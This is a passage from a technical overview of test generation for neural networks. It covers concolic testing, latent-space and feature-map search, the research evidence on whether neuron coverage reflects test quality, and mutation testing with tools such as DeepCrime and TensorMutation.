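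Sun, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*, therefore use test runs to decide which pattern to try next. The word "concolic" combines "concrete", for running the network on actual inputs, and "symbolic", for the calculation. Their tool, DeepConcolic, needs only one network and can start from a single input:

```
tests = {one seed}
repeat until every requirement is met or given up:
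    pick the unmet requirement and the test closest to meeting it
    solve for a new input near that test that meets the requirement
    if the new input is valid: add it to the tests
    if the cost limit is reached: give up on this requirement
```

For neuron coverage, the closest test is the one that gives an inactive neuron the highest sum u. Here too, the value before the ReLU is essential because all inactive neurons output 0. Sums can be much larger in some layers than in others, so the tool first scales the sums in each layer to a similar size.

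At a, the sum is −0.4 for h3 and −0.7 for h2, so the tool would start with h3 and find (1.0, 0.5). At this new test, the sum for h2 is −0.5, which is closer to zero than the −0.7 at a. Solving from there gives (0.75, 0.75), because neuron coverage lets the other neurons in the same layer change freely. With the tiny margins, the three tests reach full neuron coverage, and all of them pass.

DeepConcolic also accepts requirements that don't concern individual neurons, such as finding two nearby inputs whose outputs differ by more than c times the distance between the inputs. If distance is the larger of the changes in x1 and x2, the small network's output changes at most twice as fast as its input while h3 is off, and up to four times as fast while h3 is on. With c = 3, only pairs that involve the region where h3 is on can meet the requirement. For example, (0.9, 0.8) and (0.95, 0.85) are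 0.05 apart, and their outputs, which are both wrong, differ by 0.2. This requirement is a better guide to the fault than neuron coverage, although the fault affects only a third of the region where h3 is on.

Guo and colleagues write in their 2025 survey that concolic testing still focuses on neuron activation, which gives only a shallow picture of a network's behaviour. The requirement on changes in output is an exception.

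The main limitation is network size. In *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, Sun and colleagues used linear programs on ten digit classifiers, the largest with 378 hidden neurons. One call took 0.49 to 0.94 seconds on a laptop, and longer for deeper neurons because the program must describe every earlier layer. At this speed, calling it once for each of the 2,860 neuron pairs in the first network would take less than 45 minutes. Considering only the ten strongest connections into each neuron gave similar coverage with fewer tests. Between 5.8 and 18.9 per cent of the test pairs for sign-sign coverage were adversarial examples.

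For CIFAR-10 and the large ImageNet classifier VGG16, Sun and colleagues used a gradient search instead. It starts with two inputs and moves the second closer to the first if too many neurons change sign, or further away if too few do. This works on large networks but no longer guarantees finding a solution for a given pattern whenever one exists. The adversarial examples for VGG16 typically had very small changes in about half of all pixels. Such changes rarely alter what a person sees, but they don't resemble real-world conditions such as rain or dirt.

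Testers also need a type of network that their tool supports. According to *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (2021), DeepConcolic takes a feed-forward network, its training data and labelled test data, and supports both fully connected layers and convolutional layers, which are the usual kind for images.

### Searching over features

Changing individual pixels produces variations of an existing picture, but it won't turn a pedestrian around or make a handwritten digit lean to the left. To make changes like these, a generator can alter a compact description of the picture and then build a new picture from it.

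The description can be a point in the latent space of a generative model, such as the short list of numbers a variational autoencoder uses to represent an input. Sinvad searches this space. It encodes a seed, changes some of the numbers, decodes the result and runs the network being tested on it. It then keeps the candidates that come closest to a wrong answer and combines them into new ones. Testers need a trained autoencoder and the tested network's outputs, but not that network's weights.

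*Many-Objective Search-Based Coverage-Guided Automatic Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Wong and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a search through plausible images instead of all possible ones. Plausible images can still have the wrong label, as most of Sinvad's house numbers did, because a path through the latent space from a 5 to a 6 passes through well-formed digits.

Diffusion models build a picture by starting from random noise and gradually removing it. Testers can steer this process with an additional network, such as ControlNet, but they usually have to train that network on a suitable dataset first. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* avoids this step by using a small network to adjust the diffusion model separately for each picture, so testers can use diffusion models for tasks that have no such dataset. The paper also argues that generative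 methods explore more of the input space because they don't depend on the available seeds. However, Maryam and colleagues found that many of the failures that diffusion models produce are false.

Other generators use features that people can name. DeepHyperion, for example, divides a few features into intervals, which together form a map of cells, and looks for the input in each cell that comes closest to failing. This is an illumination search:

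```
fill some cells of the map with seeds
repeat until time runs out:
    x = the input stored in a random filled cell
    y = x with a small change
    find y's cell from its features
    if the cell is empty or y is closer to failing than its input:
        store y in the cell
```

For the small network, the features could be the average of the two inputs and the difference between them. For inputs where x1 is larger, splitting each feature into four intervals gives 16 cells, of which 12 are reachable. A complete map would show failures in two cells, both with an average above 0.75. A developer could see from this that the network fails when both inputs are high, which is more useful than a list of failing points. With photographs, someone first has to choose the features and write a program to measure them.

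### Pursuing several kinds of coverage at once

Test inputs generated to satisfy one coverage criterion may score poorly on others. Li and colleagues therefore search for images that score well on three criteria at once: k-multisection, boundary and strong activation coverage.

These goals conflict, because the same neuron output can't count towards both k-multisection and boundary coverage. In the earlier example with four sections per neuron, input a reaches three of the 12 sections and no boundary region. Input c reaches only two sections but one boundary region. Neither input is better in every respect, so a many-objective search keeps both and continues from each.

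Li and colleagues describe each candidate as a list of changes to regions of a picture. With three regions, the list (1, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0, 2, 3, 4) has this meaning:

- 1, 0, 1: change the first and third regions and leave the second alone.
- 2, 1, 0: change the brightness of the first region and the contrast of the third. The middle entry has no effect.
- 2, 3, 4: use strength 2 in the first region and 4 in the third. Again, the middle entry has no effect.

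The program combines and alters such lists, as in breeding, and applies DeepHunter's limits on pixel changes. It is also more likely to select seeds it has used less often. Li and colleagues report that their improved search raised coverage by about 12 per cent on VGG16 and 40 per cent on small digit classifiers.

Two of the search's three goals, boundary coverage and strong activation coverage, are almost the same. The same tests increase both for any ReLU neuron that was off for some training input, so the search has only two independent goals for such neurons. An earlier program mentioned by Li and colleagues combines coverage with disagreement between networks, and these two goals overlap much less.

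### Choosing a method

The published figures come from different computers and tasks, so they allow only a rough comparison:

| Method | Access needed | Largest network reported | Reported cost | Realism of the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search in DeepXplore | Gradients of at least two networks | 94,059 neurons | About 1 second per disagreement | Depends on the restrictions, such as lighting only |
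| Fuzzing in DeepHunter | Neuron outputs | 94,059 neurons | 24 hours per run | Familiar changes such as blur and rotation, within limits |
| Linear programming | All weights and biases | 378 hidden neurons | 0.49 to 0.94 seconds per call | Faint changes to many pixels |
| Latent-space search in Sinvad | Network outputs and a generative model | EfficientNetB3, an ImageNet classifier | Depends on the generative model | Resembles the training data, but the label may change |

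Linear programming is therefore an option for small control networks with a few dozen inputs, where its exact answers are most valuable. For a large perception network, testers have to choose among the other three methods. Fuzzing is the easiest to apply to a converted network, because it needs no gradients and the original network can serve as the oracle.

Most of these figures are from 2017 and 2018. *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (2025) compares four generators under the same conditions: DeepHunter, Sinvad, DeepFault and AdvGAN. DeepFault uses gradients to activate neurons that it associates with errors, and AdvGAN trains a generative network to produce adversarial changes. The paper tests the generators on three classifiers of increasing size, from a small digit classifier to EfficientNetB3. It does not include a symbolic method.

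It measures how many defects each generator finds, how often the network's answer changes, how similar the new picture is to the seed according to another neural network, and how much the pixels change. It does not measure how people judge the label. Generators that stay close to the seed do better on the two similarity measures, so a clear, correctly labelled 5 in completely different handwriting would score worse than the original 5 with a little noise.

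## Whether higher coverage means better tests

DeepXplore and DeepHunter search for inputs that exercise new parts of a network, because their inventors expect such inputs to expose more faults. Three separate claims support this expectation:

- Coverage rises when testers add failing inputs to a test set.
- A search that aims for higher coverage finds more failures than the same search without that aim.
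- Retraining a network on inputs that raise coverage improves it more than retraining on other inputs.

One claim can hold without the others. Adding the failing input c to a and b raises neuron coverage in the small network, but adding the correctly classified point (0.8, 0.95) instead raises it just as much. If that point is already in the test set, adding c doesn't raise neuron coverage.

Pei and colleagues argued for neuron coverage partly on the grounds that it is harder to satisfy than line coverage. All 10,000 test pictures in MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, together activated only 57.7, 76.4 and 83.6 per cent of the neurons in three networks. These results do not show whether tests that activate the remaining neurons would find more faults.

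Researchers soon began to doubt that higher coverage means better tests. Zenan Li and colleagues warned in 2019 that structural coverage could be misleading, according to *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022). Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2019) found limited correlation between coverage and robustness for deep neural networks. In 2020, experiments by Harel-Canada and colleagues and by Shenao Yan and colleagues cast further doubt on coverage. Trujillo and colleagues found neuron coverage ineffective for testing deep reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error.

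*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) counts *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (Ming Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2020) among the critical studies, but also cites it for positive effects of coverage.

### Failing inputs and rising coverage

Researchers who propose a new criterion often add adversarial examples to a test set and check that coverage rises. This check proves little, because larger test sets usually have higher coverage. In the small network, five random tests have a 49 per cent chance of switching on h3 and a 19 per cent chance of finding the fault. With 20 tests, the chances rise to 93 and 57 per cent. Mixing small and large test sets in a study would therefore produce a correlation between coverage and fault detection, even for a neuron unrelated to the fault.

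Ren and colleagues controlled for test-set size in an experiment on transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. They took 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two altered versions of each: a harmless one that kept the model's answer (such as changing "How" to "Htow") and a failing one that changed it (such as changing "medicine" to "medicwne"). They then added each set of 5,000 altered texts separately to the originals and compared the rise in coverage.

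For decoder-only models, the type that includes GPT-2 and Llama, coverage rose by these numbers of percentage points:

| Criterion | Harmless versions added | Failing versions added |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| k-multisection coverage, 100 sections | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Boundary coverage | 21.6 | 22.1 |
| Strong activation coverage | 21.8 | 22.6 |
| Causality-aware coverage | 0.1 | 0.6 |

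Causality-aware coverage, a recent criterion, is the share of connections between neurons for which a statistical test detects a causal effect in the recorded outputs.

Boundary coverage responds almost entirely to how unfamiliar the input is, because misspelt words push neurons outside their training ranges whether or not the answer changes. Without the harmless versions for comparison, the rise of 22.1 points would look like strong evidence that boundary coverage responds to failures.

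The full experiment combined 11 criterion settings with three types of transformer, for 33 configurations. On average, harmless versions raised coverage by 4.6 points and failing versions by 4.8. The paper's abstract gives the difference as 0.32 points and its results section gives 0.28, but the values in its table average 0.23. Most of this small difference comes from the decoder-only models.

The difference was statistically significant in 16 of the 33 configurations, so there is probably a real effect. But it may come from the size of the changes to the text rather than from the errors. An attack program keeps changing a text until the model's answer flips, so the failing versions may differ more from their originals than the harmless ones do. On the other hand, Ren and colleagues may have underestimated the effect, because they averaged each neuron's output over the whole text, which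 can dilute a strong reaction to a single word.

Most of this research also uses adversarial examples in place of natural faults. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues know of little or no work that evaluates coverage on ordinary inputs that a network gets wrong. They add that developers also count programming mistakes and badly chosen training settings as faults.

The substitution matters because natural failures may affect a network's neurons differently from attacks. Attacks often drive neurons to unusual values, which boundary coverage detects. But a network that misses a child in fog may respond much as it does to an empty road, with every neuron in a range that training covered. This failure would not increase coverage, although a braking system's testers need to find it.

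### Searching for coverage and finding failures

Yang and colleagues compared DeepHunter with two gradient-based attacks. The fast gradient sign method changes the pixels once, by a fixed amount, in the direction that increases the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats such steps while keeping the total change within a limit. The experiment used digits, CIFAR-10, house numbers and satellite pictures, with networks ranging from LeNet-1, a digit classifier with 3,246 parameters, to VGG16, with 33.7 million.

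The gradient attacks caused significantly more misclassifications (p < 0.001), which confirmed the earlier result of Shenao Yan and colleagues. Yang and colleagues also built two versions of DeepHunter, one that changed only pixel values, brightness and contrast, and one that only shifted, scaled, sheared, rotated or blurred images. The two versions did not differ significantly (p = 0.45).

This is a good reason to use gradients when the goal is to find as many failures as possible. It is weaker evidence against coverage itself, because the methods differ in how they search as well as in their goal. The attacks use gradients to search for wrong answers, while DeepHunter makes random changes and keeps those that raise coverage.

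A fairer comparison keeps the search method the same and only adds or removes the coverage goal. Harel-Canada and colleagues did this by adding a neuron-coverage term to PGD, which, according to Yang and colleagues, made it worse at generating adversarial examples. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues report from the same work that raising neuron coverage can produce less natural inputs and can even correlate negatively with fault detection. DeepXplore also found fewer disagreements with its coverage term than without it. A gradient search that already optimizes for failures apparently gains little from also optimizing for coverage.

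Random search has no such aim, so coverage has more to offer it. Ren and colleagues tested this by fuzzing language models. They started from 1,000 texts, replaced words with synonyms, changed tenses or repeated words, and generated 10,000 new texts with each strategy:

| Guidance | Texts that changed the model's answer | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,589 | Not given |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 | 97 s |
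| Boundary coverage | 1,815 | 115 s |
| Strong activation coverage | 1,801 | 157 s |
| All three | 2,045 | 265 s |

The abstract reports a gain of 4.56 percentage points, from 15.89 to 20.45 per cent of the generated texts. In relative terms, the three criteria together found 29 per cent more failures. The introduction gives a gain of 3.35 per cent, but none of the paper's tables supports that figure. Neuron coverage alone found 15 more failures than unguided search, a difference that chance could easily explain.

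The gain from combining all three criteria is the best evidence here for coverage guidance, but it has another possible explanation. Ren and colleagues describe an unguided search that changes the original texts and a guided search that also keeps some altered texts and changes them again. Repeated changes are more likely to flip the model's answer, whatever rule decides which texts to keep. Combining the criteria makes repeated changes more frequent, because a text stays in the queue if it raises coverage on any one of them. A fair control would keep the same number of altered texts, chosen at random.

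Repeated changes can also alter the correct answer. One of the tasks is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and a change of tense can affect the answer. Some of the 2,045 texts may therefore be false failures, like many of the generated house numbers that people checked in the image studies.

For translation and summarisation, Ren and colleagues measured the fall in BLEU, a score for how closely a text matches a reference text. BLEU fell by 7.11 per cent with random changes and 10.65 per cent with all three criteria. Here too, part of the fall may not reflect errors, since a changed source sentence can have a different correct translation. The guided search took about 7,700 seconds, 29 times as long as for classification.

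### Retraining on inputs that raise coverage

Shenao Yan and colleagues asked whether a network improves as its training data cover more of it. Yang and colleagues repeated their experiment in these steps:

1. Divide the training pictures into several parts and alter the pictures in each part with DeepHunter.
2. Keep the altered pictures that the original network misclassifies and that raise coverage.
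3. Add the selected pictures part by part, so that each training set contains the one before it and has at least the same coverage.
4. Retrain the original network on each training set and compare the results.

None of the 11 measures used to judge the retrained networks improved steadily as coverage rose. These measures included the share of adversarial examples misclassified, the networks' confidence in their wrong answers and the size of the changes needed to fool them.

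Retraining has random effects, so steady improvement is a demanding standard. If each of nine steps had an 80 per cent chance of improving a measure, all nine would improve it only 13 per cent of the time. The lack of steady improvement therefore doesn't rule out an upward trend.

In a second, more direct test of the claim, Yang and colleagues again selected pictures that the network misclassified, but compared those that raised coverage with those that did not. This time they also measured coverage on the latest retrained network, as a developer would, instead of on the original. If raising coverage made misclassified pictures more useful for retraining, the pictures that raised it should have produced better networks.

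Using coverage to choose inputs for retraining gave no statistically significant benefit on any of the 11 measures (p-values from 0.079 to 0.487). This is the strongest evidence against the practice, because all the pictures in both groups were failures and only their effect on coverage differed. However, the paper doesn't report how large the differences were, and a few of the p-values are low enough that a larger experiment might find a small benefit.

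Retraining on generated pictures also made networks less accurate on ordinary ones (p = 0.002), whichever kind of generator was used. Retraining on gradient attacks made networks less accurate on DeepHunter's pictures (p = 0.024). Restricting DeepHunter to changes in pixel values, brightness and contrast did not solve this problem.

DeepHunter thus finds failures that gradient attacks miss, even though it finds fewer failures overall. Testers have good reason to use both, and to keep an unaltered test set for checking each retrained network. But the experiment doesn't show whether DeepHunter's failures differ because of its coverage goal or because random changes produce different pictures.

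### Coverage as a measure of diversity

Coverage has worked better as a measure of how varied a test set is. Ren and colleagues compared 5,000 different texts with two sets made by slightly altering a small sample of them, one with 5,000 texts and one several times larger. The paper describes the sample as a tenth of the originals in one place and as 100 texts in another. Ren and colleagues expected the different texts to have the highest coverage, followed by the larger set of altered texts and then the smaller one.

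For classification, they report this order in 26 of 33 configurations. The correct count is 25, because in one of the 26 the printed value for the larger altered set (0.481) is higher than the value for the different texts (0.479). That is still far more than the five or six that random orders would produce. For translation and summarisation, the order held in 18 of 22 configurations.

Many of the exceptions came from criteria on which coverage was already close to its maximum. BERT, an older language model with 110 million parameters, reached 100 per cent neuron coverage on all three sets with a threshold of 0.25. With a threshold of 0.75, its coverage was 83.0, 74.6 and 65.7 per cent, in the expected order. A tester who wants to compare test sets therefore needs a threshold high enough to keep coverage well below 100 per cent.

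These results partly contradict the experiments of Yuan and colleagues with noisy copies of pictures, in which NLC gave the expected order and k-multisection coverage did not. With text, k-multisection coverage gave the expected order in eight of nine classification configurations, while NLC and its update rule together gave it in only two of six, by the printed values. Noise in pictures and misspellings in text evidently affect neurons differently, so a criterion that works for one kind of data may not work for another.

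Kim, Humbatova and colleagues dispute the expected order, but their experiment supports them only for well-spread samples. How diverse altered copies are, judged by a network's neuron outputs, depends heavily on the originals. When they made noisy copies of 100 pictures from a single cluster, the average distribution of neuron outputs was about 190 times further from that of the full test set than when they chose 100 pictures at random.

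Ren and colleagues also tested whether coverage reflects the balance between classes. They compared three test sets: 2,500 texts of one class, 5,000 of the same class, and 5,000 split equally between two classes. In 30 of 33 configurations, coverage was lowest for the first set and highest for the third.

The difference in coverage between 2,500 and 5,000 texts mostly reflects size. Comparing one class with two is more informative because both sets have 5,000 texts. For BERT, adding the second class raised neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.75 from 67.5 to 83.0 per cent. A tester with labelled data can count the classes directly, so using coverage to detect added classes is mainly useful for unlabelled data.

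### How narrow the evidence is

Guo and colleagues found that 64 of the 89 papers they surveyed used MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 pixel grey images of handwritten digits, and 50 used LeNet, a family of small digit classifiers. Experiments on MNIST images do not cover conditions such as weather, distance or hidden pedestrians. Guo and colleagues list the relation between structural coverage and the goals of testing among the field's open problems.

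Researchers may also have used adversarial examples because small digit classifiers make few mistakes on natural pictures. The three LeNet networks in Yang and colleagues' experiments classify at least 98.65 per cent of the MNIST test pictures correctly. Each network gets only about 107 to 135 pictures wrong, which is too few for many comparisons between test sets, while an attack can produce thousands of failures.

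Ren and colleagues extended the evidence to much larger networks. They found similar patterns in transformers with 110 million parameters and up, but their largest model, Llama-2, has 7 billion parameters and dates from 2023. Neither they nor Yang and colleagues tested an object detector or a network that steers a vehicle, so the results may not apply to the networks that matter most in safety-critical perception and control.

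### What a tester can conclude from a coverage figure

Suppose a team adds 5,000 generated pictures to its test set and neuron coverage rises from 80 to 95 per cent. The new pictures have pushed some neurons above the activation threshold for the first time, but the team can't conclude from this that those pictures are more likely to make the network fail, or that the network has fewer undiscovered faults.

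As a control, the team can instead add 5,000 harmlessly altered copies of its old pictures to the original test set. If coverage then rises to 94 per cent, the generated pictures add only one point more than the altered copies do. If it stays near 80 per cent, the generated pictures exercise the network in ways that small alterations do not, which is a reason to examine them more closely.

Low coverage can help testers decide what to test next. If no test has switched on h3, a tester can look for inputs that do and check the answers. Among sets of five random tests of the small network, 39 per cent of those that switch on h3 find the fault, and none of the others do. Coverage helps here because the fault occurs only when one neuron, h3, is on. In a large network, testers seldom know in advance whether a fault has such a simple cause, and some neurons may be impossible to switch on with valid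 inputs.

Testers comparing two test sets by coverage should use the same network, formula and settings, and sets of equal size. The set with higher coverage is then probably more varied, provided coverage still has room to rise and the criterion has worked on similar data before. To check whether coverage helps guide a generator, testers can run the generator with and without the coverage goal for the same length of time and have people check the failures. They should not cite high coverage as evidence of a low failure rate in a safety argument, since none of these experiments connects the two.

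## Measuring whether a test set detects introduced faults

Mutation testing directly checks whether tests would notice a fault, which coverage doesn't show. Testers introduce faults into the software on purpose and count how many their tests detect.

In ordinary software, a tool makes many copies of a program and puts one small change into each, such as a minus sign in place of a plus. A changed copy is a mutant, and the rule for making the change is a mutation operator. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMutation*, describe the usual procedure:

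1. Run all tests on the original program and keep only those that pass.
2. Run these tests on every mutant.
3. Count a mutant as detected, or "killed", if at least one test gives a different result.

mutation score = detected mutants ÷ all mutants

The "or" mistake in the fragment from the NASA guide is such a mutant. The test x = 2, y = 0, z = 4 misses it, but x = 2, y = 1, z = 4 detects it, because the original code leaves z at 4 while the mutant changes it to 3.

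Mutation testing assumes that programmers usually write nearly correct code, so small changes to code resemble their mistakes. It also assumes that tests that detect simple faults tend to detect complex ones. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) cites supporting evidence from Java projects and from Google, where tests that detected mutants also caught real bugs.

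### Faults in the training or in the weights

With a neural network, testers can change the training data or the training program and train a new network, or they can change the weights of a network that has already finished training. DeepMutation has eight operators for changes before training and eight for changes after it. MuNN, another tool from 2018, has five operators, all for trained networks. DeepCrime, from 2021, only makes changes before training. Some examples:

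| Operator | What it does | Tool | New training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label error | Gives some training examples a wrong label | DeepMutation, DeepCrime | Yes |
| Layer removal | Deletes a layer from the training program | DeepMutation | Yes |
| Lower learning rate | Makes each adjustment of the weights smaller | DeepCrime | Yes |
| Different loss function | Changes how training measures mistakes | DeepCrime | Yes |
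| Gaussian fuzzing | Moves weights by random amounts, most of them small | DeepMutation | No |
| Neuron effect blocking | Stops a neuron from influencing the next layer | DeepMutation | No |

Changes to the weights can have very different effects, even in the small network:

| Change | Result | Do a and b detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Block h1 | Every input gets class 0 | Yes, a does |
| Block h2 | Every input keeps its class | No, and no other test can |
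| Block h3 | Every input gets the right class | No, and no other test can |
| Change h3's output weight from −2 to −4 | The faulty region grows | No, but (1.0, 0.63) does |

Inputs a and b score 1/4. Adding (1.0, 0.63), which switches on h3, raises the score to 2/4, the highest possible. Blocking h3 repairs the network, so it isn't a fault. Input c would reveal the change, but testers discard c in the first step because the original network fails on it.

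A change to the data or the program requires at least one training run, while changing weights takes little time. Ma and colleagues made 20 mutants with each of their five data operators, which comes to 100 training runs per network. They made 50 mutants with each operator that changes weights or neurons, without any training.

### A catalogue of real faults

DeepCrime's operators imitate mistakes that developers have made. *DeepCrime* (Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella, 2021) presents the tool as the first of its kind based on real faults. The operators come from three studies of faults that developers had described on Stack Overflow, in GitHub issue reports or in interviews. According to *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024), these studies supplied 793 faults. *DeepMetis* (2021), which uses DeepCrime to extend test sets, reports that the tool implements 24 of the 35 proposed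 operators.

One of the three studies sorted its faults into a catalogue with five main categories. Ahmed and colleagues used this catalogue to classify 86 faults they could reproduce. Wrong training settings, such as a bad learning rate, appeared in 34 of them, wrong activation functions in 33, wrong loss functions in 20 and poor training data in 20. Many programs had several faults.

The main reason for using artificial faults is that real ones are difficult to collect. Ahmed and colleagues cite a study in which researchers could reproduce only about 3 per cent of the deep-learning faults reported on GitHub and Stack Overflow.

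### Detecting a fault when training is random

Training involves chance, for example in the starting weights, so two runs of the same program produce different networks. Suppose rerunning an unchanged program changes the network's answer for one picture in 1,000. A test set of 1,000 pictures then has a 63 per cent chance of including a changed answer, and a set of 10,000 almost certainly includes at least one. If a single changed answer counted as detection, a large test set would appear to detect a fault even when none had been introduced.

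Ma and colleagues found that large test sets detect mutants too easily, so they count classes instead. A class counts as detected if the mutant gets at least one test from it wrong:

mutation score = detected classes, added up over all mutants ÷ (mutants × classes)

This makes a perfect score harder to reach, but a single changed answer still counts for a whole class.

DeepCrime uses a statistical rule that Jahangirova and Tonella introduced in 2020. Testers train several networks with the original program and several with the faulty one, then measure the accuracy of each on the test set. They count the fault as detected only if the difference in accuracy is statistically significant and also large compared with the random variation between training runs:

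effect size = difference in mean accuracy ÷ standard deviation

The following numbers are invented. The original program reaches a mean accuracy of 98.0 per cent, the standard deviation is 0.3 points for both programs, and the testers require a p-value below 0.05 and an effect size of at least 0.5:

| Networks per program | Accuracy with the fault | Effect size | p-value | Detected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
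| 5 | 97.7% | 1.0 | 0.15 | No, could be chance |
| 10 | 97.7% | 1.0 | 0.04 | Yes |
| 10 | 97.9% | 0.33 | 0.47 | No |
| 100 | 97.9% | 0.33 | 0.02 | No, effect too small |

Without a minimum effect size, testers could make almost any tiny difference count as detection by training enough networks.

The rule can miss rare but serious failures. Suppose a fault makes every retrained network miss children in fog, and the test set has three such pictures among 10,000. Accuracy falls by 0.03 percentage points, an effect size of 0.1, so the fault counts as undetected even though those three tests fail for every retrained network.

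A probabilistic version gives each input a killing probability, which is the share of network pairs in which the original is right on that input and the mutant is wrong. For each of the three foggy pictures it would be 1. Estimating this probability precisely takes many training runs. If an input kills the mutant in one pair out of five, the estimate is 0.2, but the true value could be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.72.

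The size of the introduced fault also matters. It can be too small to have a measurable effect, as removing 1 per cent of the training data may be, or so large that any test set will detect it, as when 99 per cent is removed. DeepCrime therefore uses binary search to find fault sizes that tests can detect, but not too easily. It calculates a score for each operator and averages these scores, so an operator with one possible setting counts as much as one with dozens.

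### Telling weak test sets from strong ones

Ma and colleagues tested their scores on two digit classifiers and one network for CIFAR-10. They compared test sets that sampled all ten classes evenly with sets of the same size in which about 80 per cent of the pictures came from one class. The even sets had higher mutation scores in every comparison. Mutants also got a larger share of their pictures wrong. With 1,000 test pictures, the average error rates were:

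| Network | Fault before training: even set | Fault before training: one-class set | Fault in the weights: even set | Fault in the weights: one-class set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, digits | 0.23% | 0.17% | 4.38% | 4.06% |
| B, digits | 0.66% | 0.21% | 1.55% | 1.47% |
| C, CIFAR-10 | 17.20% | 13.44% | 11.48% | 9.00% |

For both digit classifiers, faults introduced before training separated the two test sets more clearly than changed weights did. For the CIFAR-10 network, the relative difference between the sets was about 28 per cent with either method.

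This is an easy test for a mutation score. The one-class sets have only about 22 pictures from each of the other nine classes, so a score that counts detected classes will almost inevitably be lower for them. As with coverage, testers could count the labels instead. Some of the errors in mutants whose faults were introduced before training may come from retraining alone, because Ma and colleagues compared every retrained mutant with the same original network.

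A breakdown by class is more useful in practice. When the weights of network B were changed, pictures of the digit 0 detected only 16 per cent of the possible mutants, while pictures of the digit 9 detected 84 per cent. A tester could respond by adding less typical zeros, though the low score may only mean that zeros are easier to recognise.

Humbatova and colleagues compared DeepCrime with DeepMutation++, a successor to DeepMutation that changes only trained networks. DeepCrime's score was more sensitive to changes in the quality of the test set. MuFF, a 2025 tool that also works on trained networks, is nearly as sensitive as DeepCrime and produces mutants about 61 times faster, according to the paper that introduced it, as cited by Ahmed and colleagues.

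### What a mutant represents

Changing a network's weights doesn't imitate a programmer's mistake, such as typing "or" instead of "and", because nobody types the weights. The result is simply a different network, which may be worse than the original, equally good or, as with h3, better. Panichella and Liem argued in 2021 that the assumptions behind mutation testing don't carry over directly to deep learning.

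One reply is that mutants don't need to resemble human mistakes. Ma and colleagues say their operators are meant to measure the quality of test data, not to simulate such mistakes. But a score based on unrealistic faults is useful only if tests that detect them also detect real ones, which has to be shown by experiment. DeepCrime answers the objection by putting the fault where a developer could have made it, so a faulty program produces the mutant, even if nobody wrote its weights.

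Ahmed and colleagues tested whether this makes a difference. For each of their 86 real faults, they made mutants from the repaired program with DeepCrime and DeepMutation++. They trained everything five times and compared the killing probabilities of each test input for the mutant and for the real fault:

- coupling strength = sum of the smaller probabilities ÷ sum of the mutant's probabilities
- similarity = sum of the smaller probabilities ÷ sum of the larger probabilities

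Suppose three inputs have killing probabilities of 1, 0.4 and 0 for the mutant and 0.6, 0.4 and 1 for the real fault. Adding up the smaller of the two probabilities for each input gives 1.0, and adding up the larger gives 2.4. The mutant's probabilities add up to 1.4. Coupling strength is 1.0/1.4, or 0.71, because most of what detects the mutant also detects the real fault. The third input detects only the real fault, which lowers similarity to 1.0/2.4, or 0.42.

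DeepCrime's mutants had the highest median coupling strength for 56 of the 86 faults and the highest median similarity for 64. Ahmed and colleagues counted ties in DeepCrime's favour, which raises these counts somewhat. DeepCrime's mutants were also significantly closer to the real faults in the statistical tests (p < 0.001), which don't depend on how ties are counted.

Even DeepCrime's operators produced mutants that weren't very similar to real faults, with typical similarity ranging from about 0.15 to 0.25. Some dissimilarity was inevitable because the study compared every mutant of a program with the same real fault, even if the two involved different components, such as the activation function and the loss function.

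The operator with the highest coupling strength, about 0.6, removes the validation data, which developers use to monitor training. In later experiments by the same researchers, this change left the weights unchanged in 13 of 17 programs. The operator's high rank may therefore partly reflect borderline inputs, which can be misclassified because of either a real fault or random variation between training runs. DeepCrime filters out mutants that make no detectable difference, but when the filter uses only a few training runs, such mutants can pass it by chance.

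Real faults also often combine several mistakes, while DeepCrime introduces one at a time. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* suggests applying the tool repeatedly to reproduce such combinations, which would need even more training runs.

### Avoiding the retraining

In the study of 86 faults, DeepCrime produced a median of 153 mutants per program, which requires 765 training runs at five per mutant. The mutants can also take up a lot of storage. *DeepCrime mutations for MNIST* (2021) contains mutants for a single digit classifier, and the first of its two parts takes up 38.9 GB.

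Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2026), in *TensorMutation*, cite a comparison on another digit classifier in which DeepMutation++ took less than 49 minutes and DeepCrime more than 123 hours. They also review methods meant to reduce the computation. Some run only the test inputs near a boundary between classes, others leave out less useful operators, and one from 2025 groups neurons or mutants with similar weights. None of them reduces the computation needed to produce a mutant by retraining.

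TensorMutation tries to predict the result of retraining. A second neural network takes as input the weights of a trained network and a chosen fault, such as a lower learning rate, and predicts how much each weight and bias would have changed. Adding these changes to the original weights and biases gives a mutant without a training run. Ahmed and colleagues developed the method on 25,252 pairs of networks with and without an introduced fault, so it still required extensive training in advance.

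The predictions are rough. On nine programs that the second network had not seen, the median similarity between predicted and retrained mutants was 0.23. Random changes of the same size reached only 0.13, but they did better than the predictions on four of the nine programs. The median error in the weights was 1.03, slightly worse than the error of 1 from predicting no change.

Ahmed and colleagues then compared mutants with 12 real faults:

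| Mutants | Median similarity to the real fault |
|---|---|
| TensorMutation | 0.181 |
| DeepCrime | 0.130 |
| Random changes of the same size as TensorMutation's | 0.117 |
| DeepMutation++ | 0.058 |

TensorMutation's advantage is statistically significant only over DeepMutation++. More surprisingly, random changes came close to DeepCrime. If random changes of a suitable size resemble real faults almost as well as mistakes added before retraining do, the size of a fault may matter more for this measure than its origin. This conclusion is tentative because there were only 12 faults, two of which had nearly useless test sets.

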